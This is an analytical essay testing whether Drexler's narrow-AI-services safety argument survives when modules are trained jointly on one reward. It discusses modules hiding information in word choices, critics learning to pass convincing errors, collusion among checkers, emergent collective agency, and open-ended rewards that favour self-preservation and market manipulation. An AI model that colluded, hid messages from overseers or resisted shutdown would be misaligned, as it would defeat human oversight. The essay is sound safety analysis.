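Drexler's argument that narrow services are safer than one general agent depends on three assumptions. Each service has a bounded task, each has only the information its developers give it, and services that check one another are different enough not to collude. None of these assumptions is about the number of optimizers. But training services together on one reward, the usual reason for suspecting that they have become one optimizer, affects all three. It can extend the tasks beyond their bounds, it makes limits on information harder to verify, and it can make a checker useless.

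### Bounded tasks

An agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to protect itself, gain resources and improve its abilities, because these help it achieve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it is a large part of the case that advanced AI could be dangerous. Drexler replies that it applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration, which a translation system doesn't have, however intelligent it is.

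Joint training doesn't by itself make a bounded objective depend on what happens after the run. If the searcher, the summariser and the writer earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer and the run then ends, later events don't affect that reward, whether the components are one optimizer or three.

However, joint training trains every module on the final reward, even when that reward depends on distant effects. Suppose the company stops rewarding correct answers and starts rewarding subscriptions that customers renew a year later. A summariser trained only on the quality of its notes would be unaffected. Under joint training, it is trained to write whatever notes lead to renewals, which might include notes that leave out a cheaper rival. The summariser still finishes each note in a second, but its training now depends on what customers do a year later.

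Parts with short planning horizons can also combine into a system with a long one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an actor-critic system, in which a short-sighted actor and a passive critic can together plan for the long term. Suppose action A yields a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while action B yields nothing now and 10 tomorrow. The actor picks whichever action the critic scores higher. If the critic predicts total reward, the scores are 1 and 10, so the actor picks B. If the critic predicts only the next reward, the scores are 1 and 0, so the actor picks A. The actor is equally short-sighted in both cases, so the long horizon must come from what the critic learned to predict.

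A goal can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Although the game is finite, the goal sets no limit on the resources used to win it. A reward for correct answers is unbounded in the same way unless developers add limits on time and resources.

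### Limits on information

Drexler argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be absent from its outputs. Inference can extend what a system knows, but only so far. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The same limit applies between components, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded".

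This is right, and information theory has a theorem to the same effect, the data-processing inequality. Let X be a secret, Y everything that the searcher and the summariser received in training and use, and Z the note they produce. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds no matter how strange the notes look or how many optimizers wrote them.

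But it protects only secrets that no earlier module has. Suppose the summariser can read customer records, and the company wants to keep each customer's identity from the writer. If the notes are in plain English and the summariser trained alone, a person can read a sample and be fairly confident that they don't identify anyone. After joint training, the summariser may have learned to convey the identity through its choice of words, if that helps the writer earn the reward, and the notes could still look normal. If the notes have 33 places where either of two words would do, those choices can carry 33 bits, enough to pick out one person from 8.6 billion.

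Information can also reach a module through the reward. The summariser never receives the reference answers, but its parameters change in response to a reward that depends on them. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per run, so a million runs could convey at most 125 kilobytes, or about 20,000 words of plain text. The real amount would be much smaller because the updates are noisy. If the modules exchange lists of numbers instead of text, backpropagation returns a list of slopes on every run, which could carry far more. Drexler's claim allows for this, since it covers training as well as use. But a developer can't find out what information a jointly trained module lacks just by looking at the data it reads. This is an example of Shah's worry that integration makes it hard to know what information a service doesn't have.

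Drexler's partial remedy is to train another network to extract a particular kind of information from a module's messages. The summariser's notes contain customers' identities if that network can recover them, and probably don't if it can't, although he limits the method to messages that are not "adversarially opaque". Training on a shared reward doesn't particularly favour notes that hide information from the inspecting network, but it would if the developers deducted points every time that network found something.

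Limits around the whole system are much more reliable than limits between its modules. If no module has any route to the internet, communicating in a private code won't give them one.

### Checkers and collusion

Drexler wants to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that nobody trusts individually. Several systems propose answers and several others criticise them, so a deceptive answer gets through only if all the critics let it pass. The standard objection is that the systems would collude to deceive people. He thinks developers can prevent this, and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies these conditions to modules that trained together on one reward.

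| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Modules trained on one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Usually few |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it | Exposing a deception that pays costs the defector too |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Same training runs, same reward |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Repeated in training, perhaps single in use |
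| Everyone knows the conditions above hold | Participants lack that knowledge | Each has adapted to the others' habits |

Joint training mostly creates conditions that make collusion easier. It also weakens one of Drexler's safeguards, which is to use fixed systems with no memory so that each problem is a single decision without a history. Our deployed modules could be fixed and have no memory, but their parameters were shaped by a very large number of earlier rounds together. Two modules that had learned a signal during training could therefore use it without any memory of learning it.

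Drexler also considers a worst case in which almost isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate. He replies that they would also infer that there are systems unlike them, such as judges and competitors, and would see that deception was risky. That reply is much weaker if the judges were trained on the same reward as the systems they judge, because those systems would have good reason to expect leniency.

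A checker can fail without any conspiracy. Suppose the company adds a critic that can block the writer's answers, and trains both on the verdict of an automatic grader. The reward is 1 if the grader accepts an answer, −1 if it rejects one and 0 if the critic blocks it. Now suppose the critic can tell that an answer is wrong, but the grader would accept it with probability f. Letting the answer through earns, on average:

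f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

This is positive whenever f is more than a half. Training therefore favours a critic that blocks clumsy mistakes but lets through the convincing ones, which the company most needs a critic to catch.

If the critic instead earned 1 for each wrong answer it blocked and −1 for each correct one it blocked, training would favour blocking both kinds of mistake. But someone would have to identify the wrong answers without relying on the same grader, for example by paying experts to check a sample, because a separate reward based on that grader's verdicts would have the same blind spots.

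This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, but measurements do show that checks can fail even without a shared reward. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, cites an evaluation of over 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. (On a question with three wrong options, random guesses would match a third of the time.) Two such models make a poor proposer and critic, even if neither has any tendency to deceive.

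Using models from different companies helps, but not always. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in mid-2025 at the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. While four of the models were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model then created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

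Systems with separate owners and separate rewards can also end up cooperating at other people's expense. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. So although separate training makes a checker more independent, Drexler's other conditions still matter.

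### Whether separate services could become one agent anyway

If services can merge into a collective agent without joint training, keeping their training separate provides less protection. Several recent reports describe this risk as serious, though they support this mostly with argument.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes capabilities that emerge in a group from goals that emerge in a group. Narrow systems for planning research, predicting molecular properties and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Moderation bots on a social network, each built only to raise engagement or filter content, might together shift users' political views. The report attributes a goal to a group when doing so helps predict what the group does, which is Dennett's approach. It calls the discussion "quite speculative". As of February 2025,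 its writers knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Their best example of collective goals and abilities was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central control.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They consider it plausible that human-level AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose goals differ from those of their members. People might design such groups, or the groups might emerge from a market in AI services. They cite Drexler's report for the market route, which is somewhat awkward for his safety case. They add that copies of one model could have highly coordinated goals and communicate very quickly. But this is also argument rather than evidence. They describe emergence in such systems as poorly understood,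 and they leave open how far a group of identical models can achieve things that its members can't.

Reid and colleagues list "emergent collective agency" among the failures to expect in open environments, where agents run for long periods and no single organisation governs them. In one experiment they cite, populations of language models settled on shared conventions without central direction and developed strong collective biases. In another, agents prompted to think about what the others might do organised themselves into goal-directed units with stable roles. The second result is the closest any of this work comes to a collective agent, and it came from a prompt rather than a shared reward. Reid and colleagues also cite an argument, not yet backed by experiment, that specialised agents might jointly acquire dangerous abilities.

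The largest experiment found no sign of collective intelligence. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. They posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and counted a question as solved if the discussion below it reached the right answer. The agents solved 0.14% of the questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 15.7%.

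The main reason was that 98.4% of the posts got no comments at all. On the 35 questions that did get comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time, still below the single models' 14.3% and 20.0%. Li and colleagues then tried easier tasks, starting with 103 school-level maths problems in which the necessary facts were scattered across several comments. Other agents didn't reply to 93 of them, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. In a game that only required adding the next number to a sequence, 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the sequence correctly. The maths results suggest that the agents could solve the problems but rarely took part.

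This is good evidence that large numbers alone don't produce a capable collective. It provides little evidence about jointly trained systems, because MoltBook's agents had no shared reward, no assigned roles and no obligation to read one another's posts. It also doesn't rule out collective agency, since a group can be bad at exam questions and still push steadily toward some outcome. There may also be fewer independent participants than agents, since Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million of the agents.

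### One optimizer or several, bounded or open-ended

Suppose a system has three modules trained together on one reward: a forecaster that predicts share prices, a publisher that writes financial news and a trader that places orders. In the open-ended version, the reward is the net flow of money into certain accounts, as in Drexler's example. In the bounded version, the system is rewarded for selling 1,000 shares at the best price by 5 p.m. today. In both versions, it can use the internet and other AI services.

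A single optimizer with the bounded reward could still do harm. If false good news raised the price from $50 to $51, the sale would bring in an extra $1,000. People who believed the news might lose much more, and their losses wouldn't reduce the reward. But a scheme that cost more than the sale could gain wouldn't be worth it, and nothing that happened after 5 p.m. would affect the reward, so avoiding shutdown overnight or buying more computers would be a waste of effort.

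If the same system contained several optimizers, each might have learned its own objective. The publisher might favour cheerful stories, because in training they tended to come before good sales. It could then mislead readers in much the same way without aiming at the share price. If cheerful stories stopped working, it would probably keep writing them, whereas a single optimizer would try something else. The damage from one such system is limited, but many of them could still cause trouble if they all sold at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

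The open-ended reward changes which plans are worthwhile. Suppose gaining control of some computers costs $1 million and then brings in $1,000 a day. A system that counts only today's money would never do it. A system that counts all future money would break even after 1,000 days and profit from then on. It would also benefit from staying in operation, because a shutdown would end its income. A single optimizer could look for plans that use all three modules. In Drexler's scheme of betting against a company and then crashing a power grid, for example, the forecaster would estimate how a blackout would affect the share price, and the trader would place the bet beforehand.

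Several optimizers with the open-ended reward could arrive at some of the same behaviour without a plan. Suppose the publisher tends to write gloomy stories about a company when the trader has bet against it. Both earn more, so training strengthens both tendencies, though neither module plans to manipulate the market. This system would be less likely to invent a scheme that never came up in training, such as an attack on a power grid, because doing so requires planning across several kinds of action. But a trader that optimizes for money and can hire other AI services might be able to do that without the publisher's help.

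Across these cases, the reach of the reward seems to matter more than the number of optimizers. An open-ended reward makes large and lasting harm worthwhile whether there is one optimizer or several, whereas merging several optimizers into one mainly makes the harm better organised and harder to check. The reach is also easier to control, since developers write the reward themselves but need difficult tests to find out how many optimizers training has produced. None of the experiments above tested this argument, which is about incentives. Drexler's position is similar in one respect, since he regards people who might build open-ended agents, such as money-maximizers, as a particularly difficult problem.

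This argument's weak point is that a bounded reward doesn't guarantee a bounded goal. If every training run ends at 5 p.m., a trader that pursues the best price today earns the same reward as one that pursues money in the account indefinitely. The two might behave differently only after deployment, when the trader can affect tomorrow's balance. Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between the base objective and the mesa-objective applies here. Penalizing wasted computation would discourage planning beyond 5 p.m. but might not eliminate it.

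An independent critic would be most useful in that situation. If it were rewarded for finding trades that did nothing for today's sale, training would favour flagging the trader's preparations for tomorrow. Rewarding it on the sale price instead would give it no reason to flag them as long as the shares sold well.
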